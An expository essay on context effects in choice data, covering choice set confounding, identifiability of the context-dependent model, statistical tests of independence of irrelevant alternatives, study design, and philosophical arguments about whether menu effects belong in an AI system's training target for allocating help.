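Tomlinson and colleagues prove that choice set confounding can produce any choice probabilities, even if every person follows a Luce model with fixed utilities. The proof uses a separate type of person for each menu, who sees only that menu and whose fixed utilities reproduce the required probabilities there. With 20 recipients, this takes 1,048,575 types. Real populations are unlikely to be so extreme, but the theorem means that an analyst who knows only the menus and the choices cannot tell confounding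 from a real context effect.

The same ambiguity affects the parameters of context models. Tomlinson and colleagues derive a model equivalent to the CDM by using the menu as a substitute for information about the person choosing. A parameter that seems to measure how the old woman's presence affects the girl's appeal may instead measure how much the girl already appeals to the people who are offered the old woman. Either way, the model can predict new answers well if the website keeps assigning menus as before. But it can fail badly if the website changes how it assigns them.

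In a simulation with 10,000 choices at a time, the researchers made menus depend increasingly on what each person liked. As they did, models without personal information became better at predicting held-out choices from the same source and worse at predicting choices from random menus. An ordinary test on held-out data would therefore not have revealed the problem.

### Commuters, hotel guests and car buyers

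Two surveys of travel in the San Francisco area, one of trips to work and one of shopping trips, had become standard tests for context models. In the work survey, 1,661 people could drive alone, take either of two kinds of shared ride, or use public transport, and 72 per cent of them drove alone. Among the 829 people who could also cycle, 83 per cent drove alone. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it violates regularity.

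Having a bicycle as an option probably doesn't make driving more attractive. The data's compilers inferred each person's options from their circumstances. They counted walking as an option only for people less than four miles from their destination, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household. These circumstances can also affect which option a person prefers.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested whether context effects still improved the fit after they added personal characteristics, or *covariates*, to the model. They used the CDM for travel choices and the linear context logit for hotel bookings on Expedia. The table shows how much each addition raised the log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities that the model gave to the actual choices.

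| Data | Covariates alone | Context effects alone | Context effects after covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips to work | 883 | 85 | 20 (p = .08) |
| Shopping trips | 343 | 96 | 29 (p = .36) |
| Expedia hotels | 1,218 | 2,345 | 2,294 (p < 10⁻¹⁰) |

In both travel surveys, context effects were highly significant in models without covariates but lost significance when covariates were included. Confounding would produce this pattern. The loss of significance does not rule out context effects, especially since the p-value was .08 and the test covered many parameters at once, which reduces its power. But these data are poor evidence for the context effects other researchers had found in them.

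The hotel effects barely shrank, but the covariates, such as length of stay and number of children, are weak indicators of someone's taste in hotels. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore think it very likely that the covariates missed important differences in preference. The website may also have shown people hotels that suited them, so the result is compatible with real context effects, confounding or both.

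A survey of car buyers gives a clearer case of confounding. Tomlinson and Benson fitted the linear context logit to 4,654 choices, each from a menu of up to six hypothetical vehicles. One of the largest effects was that people offered more trucks seemed to like trucks more. There were similar effects for vans and station wagons. These patterns led the researchers to the survey's original description, where they learned that its designers had built each menu around the vehicle the household said it wanted to buy next, so people who already wanted trucks were shown more of them.

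The mathematics of the linear context logit explains why such a survey looks like a context effect. Suppose the weight that people put on some feature varies across the population with variance $s_0$. Each person sees $k$ options whose values on that feature are scattered around the person's own weight with variance $s$. Tomlinson and colleagues show that the resulting choices approximately follow a linear context logit with

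$$A = \frac{s_0}{s_0 + s/k}.$$

When both variances equal 1 and each menu has four options, $A$ is 0.8. An analyst would conclude that the weight on the feature rises by 0.8 for each one-unit rise in the feature's menu average, although nobody's weight depends on the menu. A strong positive effect of a feature's menu average on that feature's weight is therefore a reason to check how the menus were made.

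Random menus remove this bias but leave the problem of mixed preferences. In the sushi survey, each person ranked ten kinds drawn at random, so Tomlinson and Benson suggest that the stronger dislike of oiliness on oilier menus could be a true causal effect. However, oily options may instead have divided the votes of people who like them, as the boy and the girl did in the earlier example. A mixture of groups with fixed weights gave more than half of the context model's improvement in fit, and adding context effects to that mixture did not significantly improve the fit.

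### Reweighting, covariates and clustering

If analysts know how menus depend on people, they can correct for it by *inverse probability weighting*. This gives more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to see the menu they saw. Let $M$ be the number of different menus in the data and $x$ the person's covariates. An answer from menu $C$ gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{M \times P(C \mid x)}.$$

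The charity website has two menus. A child-minded donor sees the shorter one with probability 1/4, so each such answer gets a weight of 2. An elder-minded donor sees it with probability 3/4, so each such answer gets a weight of 2/3. The weighted number of choices for the child is then 225 × 2 + 75 × 2/3 = 500 out of a weighted total of 800, which matches the true share of 5/8. The same calculation for the longer menu also gives 500 out of 800, so the false context effect disappears.

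The method assumes *choice set ignorability*, meaning that among people with the same covariates, the menu does not depend on anything else about them. It also assumes *positivity*, meaning that people with any given covariates have some chance of seeing each menu. The travel surveys violate positivity because people without a driving licence never had driving on the menu, so weighting cannot show how they would choose if it were available.

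Reweighting also requires accurate menu probabilities, which are hard to estimate when there are many possible menus. For Expedia, Tomlinson and colleagues modelled only the average features of the hotels on each menu. Reweighting made people seem much less averse to high prices, perhaps because guests who see only suitable hotels tend to pick the cheapest. It also reduced the context effects involving price but did not eliminate them. The improvement in log-likelihood from adding context effects fell by about a fifth, from 2,345 to 1,883. Some of the apparent effect is therefore probably due to confounding, but the estimated size of the remaining effect depends on the simplified model of the menus.

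An adaptive questionnaire, which chooses each question based on earlier answers, creates a similar problem, but the researcher knows the rule. If the rule includes some randomness, the researcher also knows the exact probabilities needed for reweighting. If the questionnaire always gives the same next question after the same answers, positivity fails.

Analysts can instead put the covariates into the utilities, as in the San Francisco tests. If they fitted a separate model for each kind of donor on the charity website, they would find that child-minded donors choose the child three times in four on both menus, and elder-minded donors one time in four. This approach requires *preference ignorability*, meaning that people with the same covariates have the same choice probabilities. It also requires the right formula for how covariates affect utility. If both conditions hold, the model can predict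 both the choices of particular people and the average.

Preference ignorability is usually the harder assumption to satisfy. A website's algorithm may use only a few facts to choose a menu, whereas a person's preferences about whom to help may depend on their upbringing, religion or experience of illness. Analysts can also combine the two methods. The combined method works if the conditions for either one hold, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample.

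When there are no covariates, the menus may provide clues about the people who saw them. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped online shoppers by the items they had viewed and fitted a separate fixed-utility model to each group. These models described purchases much better than models of random groups, and better than a mixture estimated from the purchases alone. This clustering works only if people and items fall into matching types, people are more likely to see items of their own type, and each type is large enough. The method can then predict how those people would choose from other menus, but it has no basis for predicting a newcomer's choices.

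Clustering would not solve the problem on the charity website. Each donor saw only one of the two menus, so grouping donors by menu would leave both kinds of donor in each group. The models of the two groups would reproduce the misleading shares of 1/2 and 7/10.

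## What data can establish a context effect

Collecting more answers to the same questionnaire reduces chance error, but it cannot distinguish between two sets of parameter values that predict the same choice probabilities on every menu. Parameters are *identified* when only one set of values fits the choice probabilities that can be learned from the data. Identification therefore depends on which menus respondents see.

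### Why one menu size is never enough

Seshadri and colleagues prove two results about identifying the CDM, the model in which $u_{ij}$ is the effect of option $j$ on option $i$. If respondents see every menu of two different sizes, and at least one of those sizes is neither two nor the full number of options, their choice probabilities determine all the parameters, apart from a constant that never affects choices. If all the menus have the same size, the probabilities cannot determine the parameters.

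A questionnaire that uses only menus of three cannot determine every $u_{ij}$, because different values can produce the same choice probabilities. Suppose we choose one patient, A, and add 1 to every $u_{Aj}$ and 2 to every $u_{jA}$. On any menu of three that includes A, A gains 1 from each of two competitors, and each competitor gains 2 from facing A. All three utilities rise by 2, so no probability changes. On a menu of two that includes A, the same adjustment would add 1 to A and 2 to the competitor. This would change the choice probabilities, so data from menus of two can rule the adjustment out.

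With 20 recipient types, choices from all the menus of two and three are enough to identify the model's 379 free parameters. All the pairs plus the one menu of all 20 types would provide only 209 independent log-odds, which is too few. Identifying the universal logit would take choices from every one of the 1,048,555 possible menus.

The first result gives a sufficient condition, so a questionnaire with fewer menus may also work. Seshadri and colleagues give an exact test. The analyst builds a matrix with one row for each option on each menu, showing which parameters affect that option's log-odds. The data identify the CDM if and only if this matrix has rank $n(n-1)-1$, where $n$ is the number of options. For the eight kidney profiles, the required rank is 55.

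Choices between pairs alone do not determine whether adding a third option reverses a preference. Answers about A and B identify only the difference $u_{AB} - u_{BA}$, so increasing both numbers by the same amount does not change the predicted answers. In the earlier example of three patients, adding C reversed the preference between A and B. Adding 1 to both $u_{AC}$ and $u_{CA}$ gives a second model with the same pairwise predictions but no reversal.

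| Prediction | Original parameters | Altered parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 60% |
| A over C | 62% | 62% |
| B over C | 82% | 82% |
| Shares of A, B and C on one menu | 34%, 61%, 5% | 55%, 37%, 8% |

No number of pairwise answers could favour one column over the other, not even as many as Moral Machine's 39.61 million.

Choices from the larger menu would show which column is right, but not whether C made A less attractive or B more attractive. Under the original parameters, C lowers A's utility by 1 relative to B's, and either change would produce the same choice probabilities. Zhang and colleagues, who designed DeepHalo, therefore report only relative effects. They tested the model on simulated choices among four soft drinks, with 2,000 answers for every possible menu. It correctly recovered the drop in Coke's utility, relative to 7-Up's and Sprite's, when Pepsi is on the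 menu.

### What a penalty adds to pairwise data

An analyst can still fit a CDM to pairwise answers by adding *ℓ2 regularisation*, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. When many sets of parameters fit equally well, even a tiny penalty selects the one with the smallest sum. Seshadri and colleagues show that for pairwise data this gives

$$u_{xy} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{P(x \text{ over } y)}{P(y \text{ over } x)}.$$

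For the three patients, the resulting model predicts shares of 43, 47 and 10 per cent on the full menu, so B overtakes A even though no respondent has seen a menu of three. Seshadri and colleagues think such a prediction is quite possibly the best one could hope for from pairs alone, because the predicted effect of C at least depends on how A and B each did against C.

The prediction is still an artefact of the penalty. Suppose a Luce model with fixed utilities $h_x$ and $h_y$ fits the pairwise answers perfectly. The formula then gives $u_{xz} - u_{yz} = \frac{1}{2}(h_x - h_y)$, so adding any third option $z$ makes the gap between $x$ and $y$ one and a half times as large, and a 60:40 preference becomes 65:35. The fitted model contains a menu effect even though fixed utilities already explain the answers.

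Penalising only the departures from a Luce model is safer. In $u_{ij} = h_i(j) - h_j$, only $h_i(j)$ is a context effect. If the penalty applies only to that term, answers that fit a Luce model produce no context effects and the odds stay at 60:40. The analyst still fills the gap in the data with an assumption, but now assumes that a third option does not change the odds between the other two.

### What pairs can show about groups

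Pairwise questions are more useful for studying within-group interactions, because researchers can change a group's members without adding an option. Let $g$, $o$ and $w$ stand for the girl, the old woman and the woman who joins both sides. If every group has a fixed value, comparing the two questions gives

$$[V(g,w) - V(o,w)] - [V(g) - V(o)] = w_{gw} - w_{ow}.$$

The individual values cancel, leaving the difference between two pair weights. In the earlier example this difference was −0.6, and either pair could have produced it. The follow-up to Moral Machine that added an adult to a child's side and to an old person's side has the same limitation.

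A choice between helping the girl and the woman together and helping the girl alone would show which pair is responsible only if the researcher already knew the woman's own value. Choices among groups reveal differences in value but not which value counts as zero. Adding 0.6 to every group's value would change no choices but would lower both pair weights by 0.6. An option that helps nobody would supply a zero, but almost everyone would reject it, so the choices would give a poor estimate of how far the other groups' values are from zero. Another solution is to include groups of three and assume that there are no three-way interactions beyond those between pairs.

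The equation also assumes that a group's value doesn't depend on the group it is compared with. Checking this requires comparing it with other groups. Suppose people also choose between each of the same groups and two men whose combined value is 1.0. The table shows the share choosing the first group if there is a within-group interaction between the girl and the woman, and if there is instead a cross-option interaction that occurs only when the choice is between the two mixed-age groups.

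| Question | Within-group interaction | Cross-option interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Girl v old woman | 60% | 60% |
| Girl and woman v old woman and woman | 45% | 45% |
| Girl and woman v two men | 55% | 69% |
| Old woman and woman v two men | 60% | 60% |

The first two questions cannot distinguish the explanations. If group values are fixed, the old woman and the woman must do better than the girl and the woman by 0.2 in utility against every opposing group. Under the cross-option explanation, they do worse than the girl and the woman against the two men.

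Adding a single opponent provides only a weak check because the two men could produce their own cross-option interaction. Comparing four groups in all six pairings gives six log-odds. If the groups' values are fixed, three independent differences in value determine all six log-odds, which leaves three checks on that assumption. Five groups give ten log-odds and four independent differences, which leaves six checks.

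### Testing a Luce model against the CDM

Once the menus identify the CDM, an analyst can test whether it fits significantly better than a Luce model. The *likelihood-ratio test* uses

$$D = 2\,(\log L_{\text{CDM}} - \log L_{\text{Luce}}),$$

where $L$ is the highest likelihood each model can reach. The CDM always fits at least as well because the Luce model is a special case of it. If the Luce model is true and the sample is large, $D$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters:

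$$[n(n-1)-1] - (n-1) = n(n-2).$$

The formula gives 24 degrees of freedom for six options, 48 for eight and 360 for twenty. It does not apply to pairwise data, which leave half of the CDM's parameters undetermined. Eight kidney profiles in 28 pairs give 28 log-odds and 7 free utilities, so the test has 21 degrees of freedom. The 5 per cent cut-off is 32.7 with 21 degrees of freedom and 65.2 with 48, so using 48 could easily hide a real violation of the product rule.

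Seshadri and colleagues tested the method on choices among six items, simulated 1,000 times each from a Luce model, a CDM and a general model with random probabilities. When the choices came from the Luce model, the CDM test falsely rejected IIA slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, as it should. A test against the universal logit rejected IIA far too often in small and medium samples, because with six items the universal logit has 124 more parameters than the Luce model, and the chi-squared approximation needs many answers for each. When IIA was false, both tests soon rejected it almost every time as the sample grew.

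These results are encouraging for small numbers of recipient types, but they don't show that the approximation works with 20 types and 360 extra parameters. A rejection doesn't show that any individual violates IIA, since the test treats the answers as coming from one chooser. The same test rejected IIA (p = 10⁻⁷) in the San Francisco travel data, where Tomlinson and colleagues later found probable confounding.

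### The cost of a fully general test

A test against the CDM can miss departures from IIA that the CDM cannot represent. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, asked how many answers it would take to detect any departure at all. They measure a departure by $\delta$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true choices and the closest IIA model assign to any event. In the worst case, the number of answers must grow at least as fast as

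$$\frac{\sqrt{n\,2^n}}{(\log n)^{5/2}\,\delta^2}$$

when the test covers every possible menu of $n$ options. Apart from the slowly changing terms, two more recipient types double the requirement. IIA might hold on all menus except one, and a researcher who does not know which one must look everywhere.

The bound is much lower when researchers test only the menus they care about. If they test all pairs of recipients, it grows in proportion to $n$ instead of exponentially. Seshadri and Ugander also consider a single cycle of pairs, in which the first recipient is paired with the second, the second with the third, and so on until the last is paired with the first. The bound for a cycle does not grow with $n$, so they suggest this design when answers are very scarce.

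Tests that save answers by using only pairs cannot detect departures that appear only on larger menus. A test on a cycle of 20 pairs checks only whether the 20 log-odds around it sum to zero, so opposite departures can cancel. The results are also lower bounds on the number of answers a test needs, and known tests may need more. For general tests the gap is wide, because the likelihood-ratio test against the universal logit needs roughly the square of the lower bound.

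Older tests also target only some departures from IIA. The Hausman-McFadden test compares estimates made with and without one option, so it mainly detects that option's effect on choices among the others. Seshadri and Ugander describe simulations by Cheng and Long in which tests of this kind often rejected IIA when it was true, even with extraordinarily large samples, and often failed to reject it when it was false. An advantage of testing against the CDM is that researchers can say which departures the test covers.

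### Newer tests

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a test of whether pairwise data fit a Bradley-Terry model. With $n$ options and $k$ comparisons of each pair, the smallest departure from the model that the test can reliably detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$. This minimum shrinks as options are added, even if $k$ stays the same, because each new option is compared with all the others. The theory does not give the exact cut-off for rejection, so Makur and Singh estimated it in their experiments with a permutation method.

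Their analysis also shows that a small departure from the Bradley-Terry model, proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, is enough to make its ranking disagree with a simple ranking by how often each option wins. However, rejecting the model may not indicate a context effect. Makur and Singh treat "i against j" and "j against i" as different comparisons, as in sport, where one team plays at home. If questionnaire respondents favour the left-hand option, their choices would violate the model in the same way, even with no context effect among the recipients.

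For larger menus, *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) uses two surveys that asked people which of several foods was most similar to a target food. One survey used menus designed to provoke violations of IIA, and the other drew menus at random from the same 100 foods. The researchers fitted a Luce model for each target, then ran a *posterior predictive check*. The check draws plausible parameters from the fitted model, simulates new answers, and measures how far both the real and the simulated answers are from the model's predictions. This is repeated many times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the simulated answers were at least as far from the predictions as the real ones.

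Responses in both surveys violated IIA by a similar amount, so random menus can reveal violations even when the researcher doesn't know in advance which menus will produce them. Corrêa and colleagues also tested whether the respondents formed a single population and concluded that they did, which makes mixed preferences a less likely explanation. But people probably differ less about which food resembles an apple than about whom to help, and judgements of similarity depend more obviously on what else is on the menu than choices about whom to help do.

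*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a preregistered test of IIA in Jev, a commercial AI decision model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. These probabilities avoid much of the sampling error in human answers, but Jev rounds them to the nearest 0.01. If Jev reports 0.90 for one option and 0.02 for another, the odds between them could be anywhere from about 36 to 60, so a change within that range need not violate IIA.

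### A worked study design

Suppose researchers use eight patient profiles to test whether a third patient changes people's choice between two others. The profiles form 28 menus of two and 56 menus of three, which together identify the CDM. The researchers recruit 700 people, give each person 12 randomly drawn menus of each size, and randomise the patients' positions on the screen. Each menu of two then gets about 300 answers and each menu of three about 150.

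Random menus prevent choice set confounding, but people still differ and make mistakes. The researchers therefore repeat six of the 24 questions later in the session with the positions shuffled, so each person answers 30 questions. The repeats measure how often people change their answer when the menu stays the same. That rate is the benchmark for judging how often they switch after C is added.

Every answer needs a respondent identifier. Answers from one person tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number from different people. If 100 people give ten answers each and the correlation within a person is 0.2, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as $1{,}000 / (1 + 9 \times 0.2) \approx 357$ independent ones. Identifiers also let the researchers follow individuals. With random menus, each person would see about nine of their 12 pairs again as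 part of a menu of three.

The researchers then fit a Luce model, a mixture of Luce models that lets people have different fixed utilities, and a CDM with a penalty on its context effects. To set the penalty, they leave out eight of the 56 menus of three, fit the CDM to the remaining data with several penalties, and choose the one that best predicts the missing menus. They do this seven times, so that each menu of three is left out once. If they left out random answers instead of whole menus, a model could predict those answers by memorising the shares on each menu, noise included.

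The mixture is the right benchmark for the CDM. To test whether the CDM's advantage is larger than chance would produce, the researchers can simulate answers from the fitted mixture, using the same people and menus, and refit both models to each simulated data set. These simulations replace the chi-squared cut-off, which assumes independent answers from one population.

The required sample size depends on how large a change the researchers hope to find and how many changes they test. Testing all 190 pairs of 20 recipient types at the 5 per cent level would produce 9.5 false positives on average. The *Bonferroni correction* prevents this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. The table gives the approximate number of independent answers needed in each context for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference.

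| Difference between contexts | One test at 5% | Three tests, corrected | 190 tests, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% v 40% | 97 | 129 | 250 |
| 60% v 50% | 387 | 517 | 996 |

These numbers count only people who chose A or B. If a third of respondents choose C from the menu of three, 97 usable answers require about 146 people, so the design aims for 150. That is enough to detect a change from 60 to 40 per cent in a single comparison, but not from 60 to 50. It is also too small to confirm discoveries, because the eight profiles allow 168 combinations of a pair and a third patient.

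The researchers should therefore use the first sample to search for effects, then choose perhaps three, preregister the direction of each, and test them on new people. Effects that stand out among 168 candidates usually look larger than they are, so if the first sample shows a shift from 60 to 40 per cent, the second should be large enough to detect a shift from 60 to 50. That requires about 517 people who see the pair and 775 who see the menu of three, if a third of those who see the menu choose C. The same 1,300 or so people can answer all three questions, with the version of each assigned at random.

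A rise in B's overall share when C is added to the menu would be the most informative effect to confirm, because no mixture of people with fixed utilities can produce it if menus are assigned at random. Detecting a rise from 40 to 61 per cent, as in the three-patient example, takes only about 88 answers to each menu, including answers that choose C. The researchers would still need to check that careless answers were not more common on the longer menu.

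To establish a reversal, researchers must show that most people prefer A when C is absent and that most prefer B when C is present, not just that the shares differ between contexts. With 97 answers and a true share of 60 per cent, the observed share has only an even chance of being significantly above one half. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing both majorities, researchers need about 260 usable answers in each context, even if the true shares preferring A are 60 per cent without C and 40 per cent with it.

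## Whether a real context effect belongs in a training target

A large, well-designed study can show that people reverse a preference when another option is added, but developers still have to decide whether an AI system should do the same. The *training target* is the function that a system learns to maximise, and people's answers contain real effects that nobody would want in that function. In the Swedish helping study, for example, participants tended to choose whichever of two identical projects came first. A model of those answers needs a term for project order, which could otherwise distort its other estimates. Developers would then drop that term from the target, since being listed first gives a patient no stronger claim to treatment. It is less obvious which context effects they should also drop.

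### The case for removing menu effects

The argument for removing menu effects has two premises.

1. An option that nobody takes gives no reason to prefer one of the other options to another.
2. A training target should reflect only reasons for helping one group rather than another.

If both are true, the target should ignore any effect that an unchosen option has on the choice between the others. In the earlier example of three kidney patients, most respondents chose A over B, but most chose B once C was added. Hardly anyone chose C, and neither A nor B had become sicker or more likely to benefit. At least one of the two majorities must then be a poor guide to who should get the kidney.

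The argument does not show which choice to keep. It may not be the choice between A and B alone, because a longer menu can improve people's judgement. Kogut and Ritov think that donors give more weight to the number of children when they can compare two cases, and many people would call that an improvement.

This argument doesn't apply to within-group interactions, because an option helps every member of its group. If the old woman and the man are a couple, helping them together achieves something that helping either of them with a stranger does not. The argument also doesn't apply to cross-option interactions on a menu of two, where the competing option is one of the two being compared.

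### Menus that carry information

The premise about untaken options is harder to defend than it looks. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that judging whether choices are consistent requires referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

In a hypothetical case, an aid worker can send a medical team to village A or village B, and she chooses A because more people are ill there. Then a third option, evacuating village B, appears on her list. She infers that B is in danger and sends the team there, because an evacuation would take too long. Her choice between A and B has reversed because of an option she did not take. Someone who saw only her choices would record a violation of IIA, but both choices make sense if her aim is to send the team where it is needed most.

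A defender of IIA can reply that the options have changed. On the shorter menu, B was a village the worker believed to be safe, and on the longer one it was a village in danger. If the analyst includes danger as a feature of the option, fixed utilities can explain both choices. Researchers can test this explanation by stating the danger in both versions of the question. If the explanation is right, adding the evacuation should then no longer affect the choice.

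Other added options change which choices are right without providing information. Shallow and colleagues describe a trolley case by the legal scholar John Mikhail, in which the trolley can be diverted onto a side track with a person on it or onto an empty one. Diverting it onto the person becomes wrong when the empty track is available. This menu effect is clearly justified, but it does not undermine the premise, because people would take the empty track. A system that picks the best option would too, and would never need to rank the other two options.

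### Saving one child when both could be saved

A counterexample needs an added option that people don't choose but that still matters. The philosopher Joe Horton published one in 2017, and Pummer (2019) examines it in detail in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, save one child and lose your arms, or save both and lose your arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so large, but saving only one seems wrong because you could save the other as well with no further sacrifice.

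If saving both children were impossible, saving one would be permissible, even heroic. When saving both is possible, saving only one is wrong, even for someone who dislikes one of the children and will never save both. This violates a consistency condition that Pummer traces to earlier work by Sen. Under this condition, if two options are both permissible when they are the only ones available, adding a third should leave both permissible or neither.

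Horton asks what we should tell a person who is willing to save one child but not both. If we ought to prefer permissible acts to wrong ones, this person ought to let both children die, which seems absurd. Horton's solution is that anyone willing to make the sacrifice ought to save both children or, failing that, one. Pummer objects that, on this view, nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever does more than duty requires. It would also mean that someone who was willing to help but held back acted wrongly, while someone who was never willing did not.

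Pummer instead denies that whether an act is "permissible" or "wrong" settles what a person should do once they have ruled out the best option. He imagines that you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that will also drop you into a pit of hot coals. A second button would do the same and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Doing nothing is permissible and pressing the first button is wrong, but it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second button to let the hundred children die. He thinks you ought to do the best act or nothing, but may do the next best if you aren't going to do the best.

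This gives defenders of IIA a good reply. Saving both children is better than saving one, and saving one is better than saving none, whichever options are available. The menu affects only whether the helper has an excuse for doing less than the best, and that excuse depends on what the helper would lose. If helping required no sacrifice, Pummer thinks it plausible that you ought to save both children, or one if you couldn't save both. A hospital's allocation system makes no such sacrifice, so it could use the same ranking on every menu. A system that advises people on whether to become living donors would also need to represent when they are permitted to do less than the best.

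A variant of the case is harder to answer in this way. You can do nothing, give up both arms to save a child's left arm, or give up both arms to save that child's left arm and another child's life. With only the first two options available, many people would consider either permissible. Pummer suggests that when the third is added, saving only the arm is arguably so disrespectful to the other child that it becomes worse than doing nothing. If so, adding the third option changes the ranking of the first two, although the example still depends on a personal sacrifice.

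Choices might not reveal such judgements. Suppose half of the respondents would never give up their arms, while the other half would do so to save as many children as possible. If saving both children is impossible, half do nothing and half save one. If it is possible, half do nothing, half save both and nobody saves only one. Adding the option to save both changes the odds between doing nothing and saving one, even though every respondent has a fixed ranking and may have no opinion on whether saving only one is wrong.

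### Claims that count on one menu and not on another

Limited aggregation is a case in which the helper sacrifices nothing. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, explains both judgements with the principle *Aggregate Relevant Claims* (ARC). Under this principle, a person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. The right option is the one that satisfies the largest total of claims that count, weighted by their strength.

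Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for whether a weaker claim counts against a stronger one. We imagine that the weaker claim is our own and that we care about ourselves as much as morality allows. The claim counts if we could then permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. Paraplegia counts against death because a person may use their own resources to avoid paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life. A headache does not count against death because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

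This principle can produce a reversal. Suppose a health service can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger. A lost finger counts against paraplegia, and Voorhoeve assumes that the billion fingers outweigh the thousand cases of paraplegia. Now suppose the service gains a third option, saving one person from death. The fingers no longer count, because losing a finger is too small a harm compared with death. The thousand cases of paraplegia do count and outweigh the one death, so the service should save the thousand. Adding the third option has reversed the choice between the other two, even though the service doesn't choose it.

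Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people in which 63.9 per cent said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31.2 per cent said neither could, and 4.1 per cent said both could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve does not regard them as representative even of philosophers. Each question also had only two options, so the survey shows that ARC matches common judgements about pairs but does not show whether people accept the reversal with three options.

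*Full aggregation*, which counts every claim on every menu, avoids the reversal. If a billion fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, and those cases outweigh one death, then the fingers also outweigh the death, and the service should save the fingers on both menus. But full aggregation implies that enough headaches could outweigh a life. Always satisfying the strongest single claim is also consistent, but it means saving one life rather than preventing any number of cases of paraplegia.

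Critics of ARC argue that the reversal is strange in itself. A health service that follows ARC must find out whether the dying person can be saved, even though it knows it will not save him. And if respect for him is the reason to ignore the fingers, it is odd that this respect benefits only the people facing paraplegia.

Voorhoeve answers with an everyday case. You have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker, but you prefer to live alone, which is permissible. Then a friend to whom you once promised to return a similar favour asks to stay. You may not break the promise just to protect your privacy, but you may break it to take in the asylum seeker. If your routine must be disrupted anyway, you would rather do more good, so you take in the asylum seeker. Although you turn your friend down, the request changes your choice between the other two options. It would be sensible to check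 whether the friend had really asked. The analogy shows convincingly that an option can matter without being taken, but it is less clear that a dying person's claim works like a promise.

### What fuller descriptions can rescue

Defenders of IIA can again say that the options have changed, since living alone now also means breaking a promise. Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, points out that even utilitarians need to describe options in this way. In his example, one of three candidates will receive some good. Other people would be happiest if A received it, less happy with B and least happy with C, but C would be very unhappy about losing to A in particular.

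Suppose everyone else's happiness is 3 if A receives a benefit, 2 if B does and 1 if C does, and C's unhappiness at losing to A is −5. If only A and B are candidates, a utilitarian chooses A. If C is also a candidate, the totals are −2 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so the utilitarian chooses B. Adding C changes the choice from A to B even though C is not chosen, but the ranking is stable if the description of each option includes C's reaction. Tomlin concludes that such disputes are about which facts are morally relevant, not about which theories are consistent.

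However, describing the options more fully can make any pattern of choices consistent with IIA, even a preference for whichever project comes first on the page. IIA rules something out only after someone has decided which differences between options may count. That decision has to come from outside the choice data, as Sen argues.

Even a principle that justifies one reversal can produce others that are hard to defend. Tomlin shows this by applying ARC to groups whose members have claims of different strengths. In the table, a death has a strength of 9.95, a severe impairment 1 and a mild impairment 0.11, all invented to fit his assumptions. Mild impairments count against severe ones but not against death.

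| Original options | Choice | Change | Totals of claims that count | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mild (11) v 10 severe (10) | 100 mild | A dying person becomes a third option | 0 v 10 v 9.95 | 10 severe |
| 1 dying (9.95) v 10 severe (10) | 10 severe | 10 mild join each side | 11.05 v 10 | The dying person's side |
| 100 mild (11) v 10 severe (10) | 100 mild | A dying person joins the 100 | 9.95 v 10 | 10 severe |

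The top row has the same form as the fingers case, and Tomlin finds the defence of that reversal convincing. The other two rows come from different readings of "strongest competing claim". In the middle row, each claim is compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Mild impairments on the dying person's side count because they compete only with severe ones, while identical impairments on the other side do not count because they compete with a death. Adding one mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion to the other side would also reverse the choice. In the bottom row, every claim is compared with the strongest claim anywhere, so a rescuer should turn away from a group because someone in it is dying.

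Respect for the dying person does not explain either of these reversals. In the middle row, ten severe impairments already justified leaving that person to die, and the ten people are still there. In the bottom row, the dying person would be saved along with the hundred. A principle that explains a reversal must therefore also give acceptable results in the other groups a system will encounter.

### What a fitted model cannot tell

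Suppose two surveys produce the same choice shares on every menu. In the first, A, B and C are the three kidney patients, and C is a slightly worse candidate than B who makes B look better by comparison. In the second, respondents can send a medical team to village A or village B, and option C is to evacuate village B. In both surveys, most people choose A when C is absent and B when C is present. A CDM would have the same parameters for both, even though the kidney reversal is a framing effect and the village reversal is a reasonable response to new information. Collecting more answers to the same questions would not help distinguish the two kinds of reversal.

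Researchers could change the questions so that the explanations predict different answers. For the reversal about fingers and paraplegia, one version would omit the dying person, another would say that he cannot be saved, and a third would offer to save him. If respondents follow ARC, their preference should switch only in the third version. If the mention of death makes them focus on serious harms, their preference should switch in the second version as well.

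Researchers could also show people their own reversals and ask whether they want to keep both answers, change one or say they have no preference. Someone who keeps both could give a reason, which the researchers would test on new cases. If someone says they switched because an evacuation signals danger, they should also switch when a news report signals the same danger.

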